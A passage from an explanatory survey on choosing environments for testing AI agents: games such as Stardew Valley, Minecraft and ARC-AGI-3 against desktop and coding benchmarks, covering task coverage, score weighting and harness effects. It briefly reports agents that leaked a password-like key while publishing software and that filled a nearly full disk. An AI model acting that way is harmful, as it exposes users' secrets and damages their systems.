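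| Households and robots | Text or camera images | From "open the fridge" to a small arm movement | Dozens of commands to thousands of control steps | Positions and states of objects | Usually not | Model, plus a graphics processor for realistic simulators | 64.9% (RoboDojo Sim) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Text | Command or file edit | Often hours for a person | Software tests | No | Model, plus a machine to run the tests | 80.3% |
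| Customer service and business workflows | Text | Message or database command | One conversation (tau-bench) | Final database (tau-bench) | No | Model, plus a second model as the customer | 53.9% (AutomationBench) |
| Vending-Bench | Text | Email, order or price change | Months of simulated time | Final balance | No | $4–160 for input (estimate) | No percentage (scored in dollars) |

The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the environments by difficulty, because they come from different models with different harnesses, and some tests are much older than others. OSWorld and the robot tests have results for several of the strongest models of late 2026, but StarDojo has no published scores for any of them.

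### Which environments test planning?

One way to check whether a benchmark tests planning is to look at how far failed runs get. PhyAgentOS's failed runs in StarDojo earned about 2% partial credit on average. In OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit, so its failed runs averaged (54.8 − 20.6) ÷ (100 − 20.6), or 43%. MiniMax M3 completed only 4.6% of the tasks, but its failed runs still averaged about 19%.

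Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since OSWorld 2.0 has many checkpoints per task and some are easy to pass. But the agents also fail in different ways. Many farm agents get stuck on navigation before their planning is tested, whereas the desktop agents mostly operated the software competently. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the desktop agents' failures to dropping requirements, overlooking information that arrived midway, guessing when they should have asked, and not checking the result. At present, these long desktop tasks are the better test of planning.

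They also show how planning problems grow with task length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Longer tasks may be harder in other ways, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. StarDojo's easy tasks, which account for nearly all its successes, end within 30 steps, so they can't show this kind of decline.

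Tasks with many steps do not always require much planning during the run. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares an agent that chose each WebArena action as it went along with one that wrote its full plan at the start. They scored 38.4% and 36.3%, a difference of about 17 tasks in 812. Because planning in advance worked nearly as well, many of the tasks these agents completed probably contained few surprises. The result is weaker evidence about the roughly 60% of tasks that each agent failed, where adapting to surprises may matter more.

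Testing recovery requires a world in which mistakes have consequences but don't end the run. In a season of Stardew Valley, a player who plants too late loses the crop and the money spent on it, but has time to earn the money back. NetHack rewards caution more than repair, because death ends the game. In software work, an agent can run the tests, see what broke and undo the change, so recovery takes little effort. The desktop agents in OSWorld 2.0 spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own errors, although uncorrected errors caused many of their failures.

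Exploration matters most when the agent doesn't know where to look or what the rules are. Kim and colleagues describe an agent that had to find an old article in a news archive. It kept pressing the "load more" button until it ran out of turns and never used the search form on the same page. Tau-bench requires little exploration, because the agent receives a list of its tools and a rulebook. ARC-AGI-3 requires the most, because its games are unfamiliar and come without instructions.

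Models can also rely on memory instead of planning. ALFWorld has only six task types, so an agent that has learned to find an object, heat it and put it down can reuse that routine in other kitchens. The SWE-bench Verified problems come from popular public projects whose fixes were online before the newest models were trained. Mythos 5 scores about 15 points lower on SWE-bench Pro, which has fewer public solutions, as we would expect if memory had helped on Verified. But the Pro tasks are also harder, so we can't tell from the drop alone how much of the Verified score came from memory.

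Games have the same weakness. Fans have written down nearly every recipe, timetable and crop price in Stardew Valley, so a famous game like this tests whether an agent can apply what it has read more than whether it can work out how a new world behaves.

### Which environments test perception?

An environment only tests perception if the agent needs the pixels, and WebArena agents often don't. WebArena's highest score in May came from a system built on DeepSeek v3.2, a language model that accepts only text. StarDojo's highest published score also comes from a text-only agent, PhyAgentOS. StarDojo's harness lists the contents of the surrounding tiles in words, so an agent can find a nearby stone without recognising one by sight.

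OSWorld 2.0 gives agents only screenshots, but agents can often avoid relying on them. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its action budget on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface. An agent that can read a spreadsheet's contents with a command doesn't need to read the cells on the screen. Forty-five of the 108 tasks leave less choice because they require visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part in the design program FreeCAD.

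**Small objects.** Many of StarDojo's target objects fill only about 1/9,200 of the screenshot. Agents that click on buttons face a similar problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a phone agent that could identify the right button and still fail because it slightly misjudged its position. The newest models are much better at locating small items. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill in professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1's many visual errors in StarDojo are therefore a poor guide to how many a current model would make.

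Stardew Valley's flat view from above removes most of the problem of judging distance. Minecraft has depth, and so do household simulators that give the agent a camera image. How much the agent has to judge distance also depends on the actions it can take. If it can choose "pick up the apple", the simulator works out how far away the apple is. In EmbodiedBench, removing the images made little difference when models had high-level household commands like this, but greatly reduced their scores when they had to steer or move an arm.

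Few environments test motion perception well. StarDojo and GameWorld pause until the model responds, and a single screenshot can't show which way a monster is moving. RobotWorld supplies up to four earlier observations with the current one, which lets the agent compare positions but not follow fast movement. In OSWorld 2.0, only six tasks have a display that keeps changing, such as a booking page with a moving pop-up. A game that keeps running, as Minecraft does in LiveCraft, is the most practical choice for studying motion. Scores will also depend on how quickly the model responds, so a slow model with good vision may do badly.

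### The same models in games and elsewhere

The cleanest comparison would run the same models, with similar harnesses, in several environments. VisualAgentBench (2024) did this with Minecraft, a simulated household, phone apps, websites and web-page design. Its web portion, WebArena-Lite, is still in use. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports a human review of all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks that corrects the automatic evaluator's scoring. But the models in the original comparison are several generations old, so its results can't establish how today's agents' performance differs between games and other work.

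The companies' own tables allow a rougher comparison. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% with partial credit on the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. The gap was larger in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where the same two models scored 7.8% and 30.2%. Robot tests can also separate models that score similarly on desktop tasks. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 5.8 points on OSWorld 2.1 and by 37.3 points on RoboDojo Sim.

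Each of these comparisons covers only two models, and a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another. Desktop scores near 90% also have less room to rise. The set-up can affect results greatly. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special harness and 66% with the standard one. Still, the figures are enough to show that no single environment can replace the others.

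### When a game is the right choice

Researchers who test agents in a game can use a large world that someone else has already built. Stardew Valley comes with weather, shops, villagers and an economy, and a new StarDojo task can be a few lines of text. For OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, XLANG Lab and its collaborators had to build 31 websites, fill them with consistent records, and have two people complete each task to check that it worked. Researchers can also restart a saved game from exactly the same point, and an agent's mistakes do no harm outside the game.

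That harmlessness is also a reason to doubt how well a game shows what an agent would do at work. A farm task has no private files to leak, and wasting seeds in it harms nobody. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, by contrast, an agent published a software project successfully but leaked a password-like key stored in one of its files. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. An employer would care about both errors.

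Critics also object that the rules and graphics of games differ from what an agent would meet in ordinary work. A recipe in Stardew Valley always needs the same ingredients, while an expense policy may be ambiguous or contradict an email. Recognising a cartoon parsnip does little to prepare an agent for reading a scanned receipt. These are good reasons not to treat a score on farm tasks as evidence about office work, however difficult the tasks are. They matter less if the claim is about a general ability, such as finding a route or learning from failed attempts, because a researcher can use a game to test that ability repeatedly while keeping everything else the same.

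OSWorld 2.0 is the better choice for testing claims about long office projects, despite its price, and good tests already exist for software work. A game is the stronger option for studying how an agent copes with moving objects, unfamiliar rules or consequences that build up over many days, provided that playing it actually requires the ability being studied. To test responses to motion, the game should keep running while the agent decides what to do. To test discovery, its rules should be new to the model. StarDojo's standard set-up meets neither condition, so it is better suited to testing whether an agent can find its way around and use what it knows. A researcher who also wants it to test vision would have to withhold the text that describes the nearby tiles.

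## Choosing tasks: how much of the game a benchmark covers

An agent's score depends on which parts of the game the tasks cover. Nobody can test everything a player might do in Stardew Valley, so every task list is a sample, and a score on it means little unless we know what range of activities the tasks were meant to represent.

StarDojo-Lite's 100 tasks might represent the full set of 1,000, the first weeks on a farm, or open-ended play in general. Tan and colleagues chose the tasks by hand and call them the most representative early-stage tasks in each category. A random sample of 100 from the full set would have let readers estimate how far scores on the sample and the full set are likely to differ. With a hand-picked set, readers have to trust the designers' judgement of which tasks are typical.

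### Drawing a coverage grid

Coverage is how much of the game and of the ability being tested the tasks sample. One way to check it is to make a grid with the game's activities as rows and difficulty and stage of the game as columns, then count the tasks in each cell. The list of activities should come from the game rather than from the benchmark. Stardew Valley tracks a player's progress in five skills: farming, mining, foraging, fishing and combat. StarDojo's five categories don't include fishing, so a grid with only those rows wouldn't show that fishing was left out.

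| Activity | Early game, easy | Early game, medium | Early game, hard | Later game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 14 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Crafting | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Exploration, including mining and foraging | 15 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Combat | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Social | 17 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fishing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Festivals, dating and marriage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Desert and Ginger Island | – | – | – | 0 |
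| Total | 56 | 27 | 17 | 0 |

The full StarDojo set extends into the middle of the game, but the Lite set stays near the start. Almost every task outside farming loads a new save, all the crops to sow are spring crops, and no task takes place below floor 15 of the mines. Some farming tasks use a more developed farm with cows and a deluxe coop, but mostly for short chores such as opening the coop.

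Tan and colleagues left fishing out of StarDojo because it is a real-time mini-game with its own controls. Leaving it out makes sense for a harness that pauses between actions, but it removes one of the few activities in the game that depend on timing. StarDojo also doesn't yet support the Desert or Ginger Island, which players reach later in the game.

Some of the filled cells contain only a few tasks. Easy combat has three, each run three times, so a model's score there comes from nine runs, and GPT-4.1's 11.1% is a single success. Nine of the 12 combat tasks require killing one, five or ten slimes, bugs or grubs. An agent that can't hit a bug fails all three bug tasks, so those tasks cover less of the game than three unrelated ones would.

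Category names can also mislead. Sixteen of the 25 social tasks are purchases, sales or building work, such as buying five beers or demolishing a shipping bin. Only the other nine involve talking to a villager, giving a present or building a friendship. The two hard social tasks are to win Harvey's friendship and to upgrade a pickaxe. Tan and colleagues say they don't claim to measure every aspect of social intelligence, but the tasks are narrower than even that suggests, and mostly test the use of shops and services.

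The difficulty labels are only a rough guide to what agents find hard. According to StarDojo's task documentation, easy social tasks are basic interactions, and the agent starts at the counter when it has something to buy or sell. But the set-up commands for talking to Alex or giving Haley a coconut don't move the character, so the agent has to find the villager first. On exploration tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 45 easy runs and 4 of 24 medium ones. One possible reason is that several medium tasks, such as foraging for a daffodil, start in the right area, while about half of the easy ones require walking to a particular place.

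Tan and colleagues' appendix lists 27 medium and 17 hard tasks, which matches the grid, so the 23 and 21 printed in their table are probably a mistake. The published success rates for medium tasks, 1.3%, 2.7% and 5.3%, fit neither count. They correspond to 1, 2 and 4 successes in 75 runs, which implies 25 medium tasks. Anyone who quotes a rate for medium tasks should therefore also give the number of successes.

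### How the mix of tasks changes the score

An overall success rate is a weighted average, and the mix of tasks supplies the weights. GPT-4.1's published rates were 21.4% on easy tasks, 2.7% on medium and zero on hard. With 56, 27 and 17 tasks at the three levels, the calculation is:

(0.56 × 21.4) + (0.27 × 2.7) + (0.17 × 0) = 12.7%

If the three levels counted equally, the same runs would score (21.4 + 2.7 + 0) ÷ 3 = 8.0%. Weighting the five activities equally instead would raise GPT-4.1's score slightly, because it did best in crafting, which has only 14 tasks.

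| Model | Published mix | Difficulty levels weighted equally | Activities weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 8.0% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7% | 6.9% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 7.1% | 9.9% |

Gemini and Claude swap places in the ranking when the difficulty levels count equally, because Claude had four successes at the medium level and Gemini had two. That difference is far too small to show which model is better.

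No choice of weights is neutral. Equal weighting by activity makes 12 combat tasks count as much as 28 exploration tasks, which may differ greatly from how people divide their time in the game. For a claim about ordinary play, the weights should follow how long players spend on each activity, which a designer could estimate from recordings. For a claim about long-term planning, the easy tasks should count for very little. In either case, the designer should fix the weights before seeing results and publish the rate for each cell, so readers with a different purpose can apply their own weights.

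### Floors, ceilings and graded difficulty

A ceiling effect, the opposite of a floor effect, occurs when nearly every agent succeeds. In both cases the runs cost money but don't help show which agents are better. One pass through StarDojo-Lite's hard tasks takes up to 17 × 150 = 2,550 steps, compared with at most 1,680 for the easy tasks and 1,350 for the medium ones. All seven original models failed every hard run, so at least 45% of their steps went on tasks that didn't help rank them.

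Deleting the hard tasks would still be a mistake, because models can improve very quickly. In SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents play the deck-building strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the easiest setting and 17% at the hardest, where GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and the other models almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest setting.

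If Epoch AI had used only the base setting, the benchmark would have gone from near its floor to near its ceiling in about six months. With only the hardest setting, it would have been almost useless for most of the models. Using both shows how fast the models have improved and how far they still are from the best players. But the gap between 98% and 17% is wide, and the game's intermediate settings would probably be better for comparing the strongest models.

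Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models know a lot about it from training. To check how much this matters, the researchers tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, but that setting is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95% of the time. The result suggests that the models weren't relying on memory alone, but it doesn't show how much memory helped. For another benchmark, based on the card game Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI looked for a somewhat obscure game in which models start weak and nothing obvious prevents them from improving. The same criteria are sensible for choosing individual tasks.

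The levels of a graded test are most informative when each differs from the next in one known way. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MINEEXPLORER*, built a test of this kind in Minecraft by varying how much the instruction leaves unsaid. A one-hop task consists of a single basic task. A task with two or more hops combines that many basic tasks, and the agent has to work out some of them for itself, such as making the tool it needs before it can mine a block. There are 260 one-hop tasks, 254 two-hop, 145 three-hop and 154 four-hop. Each run lasts up to 1,800 steps of a tenth of a second, or three minutes of play, and state checks record every milestone the agent reaches. The success rates of five of the 18 models show the pattern:

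| Model | One hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 32.7% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 28.7% | 15.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.8% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0% |

Six models scored zero on four-hop tasks but between 22% and 37% on one-hop tasks, so the easy level still gives some information about their ability. Milestones also measure partial progress. Llama never completed a four-hop task, but it reached 23.5% of the milestones, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6.

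The levels also suggest why longer tasks are harder. If a four-hop task were just four independent one-hop tasks in a row, Opus 4.6 would complete 0.777⁴, or 36%, of them, but it completed only 12.3%. For two-hop tasks, the same calculation gives 60%, but it completed 32.7%. The sharpest drop therefore comes with the second hop, when the agent first has to work out a missing step. Time isn't the main obstacle, since the model's successful multi-hop runs took an average of only 107 steps. But Ju and colleagues found that navigation was the most common cause of failure, as it was in StarDojo, and a task with more parts may also involve more places to find. The drop probably reflects both the need to work out missing steps and the extra navigation.

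Ju and colleagues also calculate a difficulty score for each task. They list 14 capabilities, such as spatial perception, causal reasoning and crafting, and mark which ones each basic task needs. They then count how often each capability appears in a basic task and its prerequisites. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared counts, divided by the square root of (number of basic tasks × 14).

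A single task that needs four capabilities scores √4 ÷ √14 = 0.53. Two unrelated tasks that each need four capabilities also score 0.53, but if the second depends on the first and needs the same four, the score rises to √(4 + 16) ÷ √28 = 0.85. Dependency between tasks therefore raises the score, while length alone does not. Ju and colleagues say that the score also rises with the diversity of capabilities, but this is only partly true. If the second task depends on the first but needs four different capabilities, the score is √(4 + 8) ÷ √28 = 0.65, lower than when it needs the same four. The score is still useful for roughly ordering tasks by difficulty, because success rates fall as it rises. For most models, they fall by around half from the easiest tasks to the hardest.

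A graded test also needs a first level that some agents can pass. StarDojo's combat tasks require one, five or ten kills, but the seven models succeeded in only two of 63 runs on the one-kill tasks. An easier task, such as hitting a monster that stands still beside the character, would be a more useful addition than one requiring 20 kills.

### Where the tasks come from

Designers who pick tasks by hand, as Tan and colleagues did, can use their knowledge of the game and make sure every task can be checked reliably. But they tend to miss whatever they didn't think of and whatever the game doesn't record as a variable. For example, many people play Stardew Valley partly to arrange and decorate a farm, but no task in the Lite set involves making the farm attractive.

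MineDojo, the Minecraft benchmark, drew on a wider range of ideas. Its documentation lists 1,581 programmatic tasks, 1,560 creative tasks and one long playthrough to defeat the Ender Dragon. A check of the game state can score a programmatic task, such as "obtain 8 bone in swampland". For the creative tasks, *MineDojo* (2022) describes collecting ideas from YouTube tutorials and using the language model GPT-3 to write many more.

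Tutorials are a good record of what players find interesting, but people are more likely to film themselves building a football stadium than finding their way home in the dark. The pool therefore probably has too many impressive projects and too few everyday problems. It also covers less of the game than its size suggests, because a designer can turn one programmatic task into dozens by changing the item, the number or the place. *MineDojo* acknowledges that these tasks are narrower and less open-ended than the creative ones. When Zheng and colleagues built MCU, they found that many of the creative tasks were repetitive or too hard.

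Ju and colleagues started from 3,382 of MCU's basic tasks and removed those that depend mainly on knowledge specific to Minecraft. Claude Opus 4.6 judged each task using a reference sheet on the game's rules, and 1,497 tasks (44%) remained. The same model then helped combine them into 1,039 longer tasks, of which human reviewers rejected 226. They rejected 11% of the one-hop tasks and 34% of the four-hop tasks, which are the hardest and were filtered most heavily.

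Opus 4.6 went on to score highest, so the benchmark may favour the model that helped to build it. Ju and colleagues point out that human review and fixed scoring rules reduce this risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro's close second place is also mildly reassuring, but repeating the filter with another company's model would be a better check.

The filter's value depends on what the benchmark is used to claim. An odd crafting recipe is a poor test of common sense, and a model trained on the Minecraft wiki can recall it. But a model without that training would have to learn the odd recipes by trying things out. The filter makes the benchmark a fairer test of general reasoning, but it also removes much of what is unusual about Minecraft, so a score on the remaining tasks doesn't measure performance on the game as people play it.

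### Many small games or one deep world

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) sample whole games instead of tasks within one game. They want to know how well a model can learn any game that people might design for other people, and they use popular games as a stand-in for that very large set. They took the top 100 games in each of five categories from Apple's App Store in 15 countries (7,500 chart entries) and added the top 500 independent games from the computer game shop Steam.

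The candidates were games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored these for suitability. A game had to be playable within a few minutes, have a numerical measure of performance, need little specialist knowledge and be simple enough to program in JavaScript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each of the final 100 games from a description, and a person played it and asked for corrections. Each game took about half an hour. Rebuilding the games avoids copyright problems and makes it less likely that a model has seen the exact game in training.

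In the experiment, 106 people played ten of the games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models from 2025 played every game three times, also for two minutes of game time. The game paused every second while the model chose its next actions. Ying and colleagues set the median human score in each game to 100 and took the geometric mean of each model's scores. The best model reached 8.5. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the low scores, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games. They were weakest at games that required memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules.

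Models scored less than 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games, and 10–30% of it on most of the others. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Ying and colleagues raised every score below 1 to 1. The choice of minimum affects the average. If a model scored 20 on 65 games and 0 on the other 35, its average would be 20^0.65 = 7.0 with a minimum of 1, but 3.1 with a minimum of 0.1. This split between games is therefore more informative than the average, because it shows that the models could make no real progress in about a third of the games.

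Each selection step leaves out some kinds of game. Ratings and review counts favour games that many people enjoy quickly, and the knowledge rule excludes games such as poker. The requirement that a game be playable within a few minutes matters most, and it would rule out Stardew Valley, even though that is a popular independent game on Steam. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their first 100 games are mostly casual ones that people learn quickly, and they plan to add longer games and more demanding social ones.

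A hundred small games with different rules and layouts give more independent evidence about an agent than a hundred tasks in a single world, where one weakness can cause many failures. In StarDojo, for example, an agent that can't find doors will fail many of the exploration and social tasks. Small games are also easier to replace once models have become familiar with them, and Ying and colleagues keep 90% of theirs private.

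But two minutes is too short for most consequences to appear. A day in Stardew Valley lasts about 14 real minutes, so one of these runs would cover a seventh of a day, and no crop would grow. An agent also couldn't discover that a villager dislikes a present and choose a better one the following week. Small games can't replace a deep world for testing abilities like these.

A deep game world is only useful as a test if agents get far enough into it. StarDojo-Lite has an easy task, harvesting five ripe parsnips, and a hard one, growing garlic from seed and harvesting it, which takes several days, but no task between them. A designer could add a crop that needs one more day of watering, then one that needs two, to measure how many days an agent can tend a plant before it forgets.

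## Setting what the agent sees, what it can do and what software surrounds it

An agent may forget to water a crop because of how its harness handles memory. StarDojo's harness keeps a record of only the previous step, so a plan made ten steps earlier is lost unless the model keeps repeating it. Tan and colleagues counted GPT-4.1's abandoned plans as planning errors, but the model might have kept to some of them with a longer memory.

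An agent's interface consists of what it observes and which actions it can choose. The interface and the rest of the harness, the software surrounding the model, can affect a score more than the choice of model. On one set of games, the same model scored 13% with one harness and 97% with another.

### Pixels or text

Tan and colleagues tested how much each kind of input contributes by running GPT-4.1 on five basic StarDojo tasks, three times per task, with the image alone, the text alone and both together. The agent did worse on every task without the text. Removing the image made it much worse at tasks that require navigation, such as walking to the bus stop or shipping a parsnip.

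Removing the text leaves many of the same facts visible on the screen, so that result suggests GPT-4.1 couldn't read the screen well enough. Removing the image takes away information, because the text covers only nearby tiles. An agent that needs a distant door may then fail however well it reasons. Better text can make up for some of the lost information. PhyAgentOS works without images and does about as well on StarDojo-Lite as the best agents that use them.

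Running each task three times per setting can reveal only large effects. If three of the six runs across two settings succeed, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three successes fall in one particular setting, even when the setting makes no difference.

Adding images can also lower a score. BALROG has a text track and an image track, and Ouyang and colleagues note in their survey of game benchmarks that models perform worse on it with visual input. This can happen when a model trusts its own misreading of a picture over correct text, as GPT-4.1 did in StarDojo. BALROG dates from late 2024, and newer models are much better at locating small objects, so the effect may have shrunk.

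### Key presses, named actions or programs

GameWorld lets agents control the same browser games in two ways. A computer-use agent sends key presses and mouse movements, including exact screen coordinates. What Ouyang and colleagues call a generalist agent picks a named action such as "jump", and software converts it into a fixed key press. Both kinds get one action per reply, and neither may bundle several decisions into one command. Each action usually lasts 200 to 500 milliseconds.

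Only five of the 13 models ran with both interfaces, so the interfaces are best compared within those five. Ouyang and colleagues found that models reached similar limits of ability with either interface. The interfaces differed more in how well models handled a longer history and how reliably they produced valid actions. This makes sense, because an agent using named actions in GameWorld doesn't have to work out coordinates but still has just as many decisions to make.

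Larger actions can remove part of the test. If Tan and colleagues had allowed StarDojo's skill for travelling straight to a named place, agents could have skipped the navigation that caused many of their failures. Allowing that skill would make sense in a study of conversation or trading, but not in a study of exploration.

An agent can also write a program that produces many moves, as Voyager did in Minecraft. A step cap that counts replies then allows far more play than one that counts moves. Long sequences are risky because the agent may not discover that it is wrong about the game until the end. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that committed to 43 moves on the assumption that it could refuel twice at the same station. The station disappeared on the first move, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy. A harness that stopped at the first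 unexpected result would have given the agent a chance to correct its plan.

### A paused or running game

StarDojo usually pauses the game while a model prepares its reply. Tan and colleagues turned this pause off for GPT-4.1, which usually took more than 10 seconds to reply. By the time it replied, a bug it was trying to kill had moved away. Chopping 20 pieces of wood, which normally takes about two in-game hours, took more than 12 and ran into the night.

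The delay alone can explain most of that difference. A Stardew Valley day covers 20 in-game hours in about 14 real minutes, so a 10-second wait takes about 14 in-game minutes. Over the task's maximum of 50 steps, these waits add up to almost 12 in-game hours.

GameWorld also has an unpaused version, GameWorld-RT. Ouyang and colleagues found that this version makes it hard to separate how fast a model reasons, how correct its choices are and how well it times its actions. A model that reasons for longer may choose better, but the game changes while it reasons. The result also depends on the model provider's servers, since the same model would do better with a faster connection.

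Pausing the game while the agent chooses an action gives a better test of its decisions, but a running game shows whether the whole system could respond fast enough in real use. Games with moving enemies are worth running both ways, because the gap between the scores estimates how much slow replies hurt the agent's performance.

### Memory, notes and tools

MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms and 100 gems, shows how much a single tool can matter. Its leaderboard has separate results for models that can run Python code and models that can't. These are the shares of available gems that five models had collected by September 2026, as Zeng and colleagues list them:

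| Model | Without tools | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.4% | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0% | 11.1% |

On MazeBench, Astra collected ten times Sol's share of the gems without tools, but only about a third more than Sol with Python. Fable 5.1 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 without tools and behind it with them, although differences of a few gems may be luck. Any comparison of models on MazeBench should therefore include the track the figures come from.

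### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes games with at least six levels each, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so slow replies do no harm. The foundation would consider including a game only if at least two of ten human testers completed every level on their first encounter with it.

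These games test whether an agent can discover how something works and then use what it has learned. They aren't open worlds, since each level has a fixed winning condition.

The score rewards economy as well as success. For each completed level:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among players who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

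A higher score doesn't always mean that an agent completed more of the game. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21, so an agent that matches the human baseline on the first four levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or 48%. An agent that finishes all six levels with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can freely reason, take notes and run simulations without losing points. This favours any harness that lets the agent try out moves in a model of the game before making them. The prompt may matter too. The official prompt tells the model to win but not how it will be scored, while the prompt in *VISTA* (2026), another harness, tells it to use as few actions as possible.

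### One model, five harnesses

ARC Prize's standard harness is deliberately plain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) identified two features of it that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

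Other teams have tested Sol on the same 25 public games with more elaborate software. Zeng and colleagues ran it in their own harness, Schema, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could keep files and run code. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports Sol's score in NOOA, a harness that instructs the agent to build a working model of each game in code.

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
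|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Codex | 62.3% |
| NOOA | 85.1% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Different teams produced these results, so a gap of a few points could come from settings or chance. But the model and the games stayed the same while the score rose by 83 points.

In Schema, the agent writes a program that predicts what each move will do. The harness checks the program against every move made so far, searches it for a route to the goal, and carries out the route one move at a time. If the game does something the program didn't predict, the harness cancels the remaining moves and returns control to the model.

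The harness can also change which model comes first. Sol scored 62.3% in Codex, while Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its own coding agent, Claude Code. Fable 5 led in Schema, with 99.2%, and in the standard harness, with about 20%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* narrows the comparison to one part of the harness, its memory. It compares the standard harness with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. This time ARC Prize ran the tests itself, on games that it doesn't publish.

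| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The usual headline comparison is 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness against 99.9% for $19,000 with the adapter, but the two results used different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Fortune reports 66% for the standard harness, slightly higher than ARC Prize's own figure. More effort raised scores a lot in the standard harness but barely changed them with the adapter, where every score was already close to 100%. The better memory also saved money because the agent reused earlier work.

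### Why public and private results don't compare

Nvidia announced an even larger improvement. AVO, its general-purpose coding agent, has a persistent memory and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. According to NVIDIA (2026), AVO took Claude Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%" and completed all 183 levels. The 100% comes from the 25 public games, but the baseline appears to be Opus 5's 30.2% on the 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models. If so, both the harness and the games changed between the two figures, and the 70-point difference can't be attributed to AVO alone. AVO's effect is probably still large, given how much other harnesses raised Sol's score on a single set of games.

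Developers can study the public games while they design a harness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an extreme example, a program released by the foundation that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

It isn't clear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. The technical report calls the public games materially easier. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private set. But Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 2.3% and 0.8%. Because the evidence conflicts, there's no reliable way to convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

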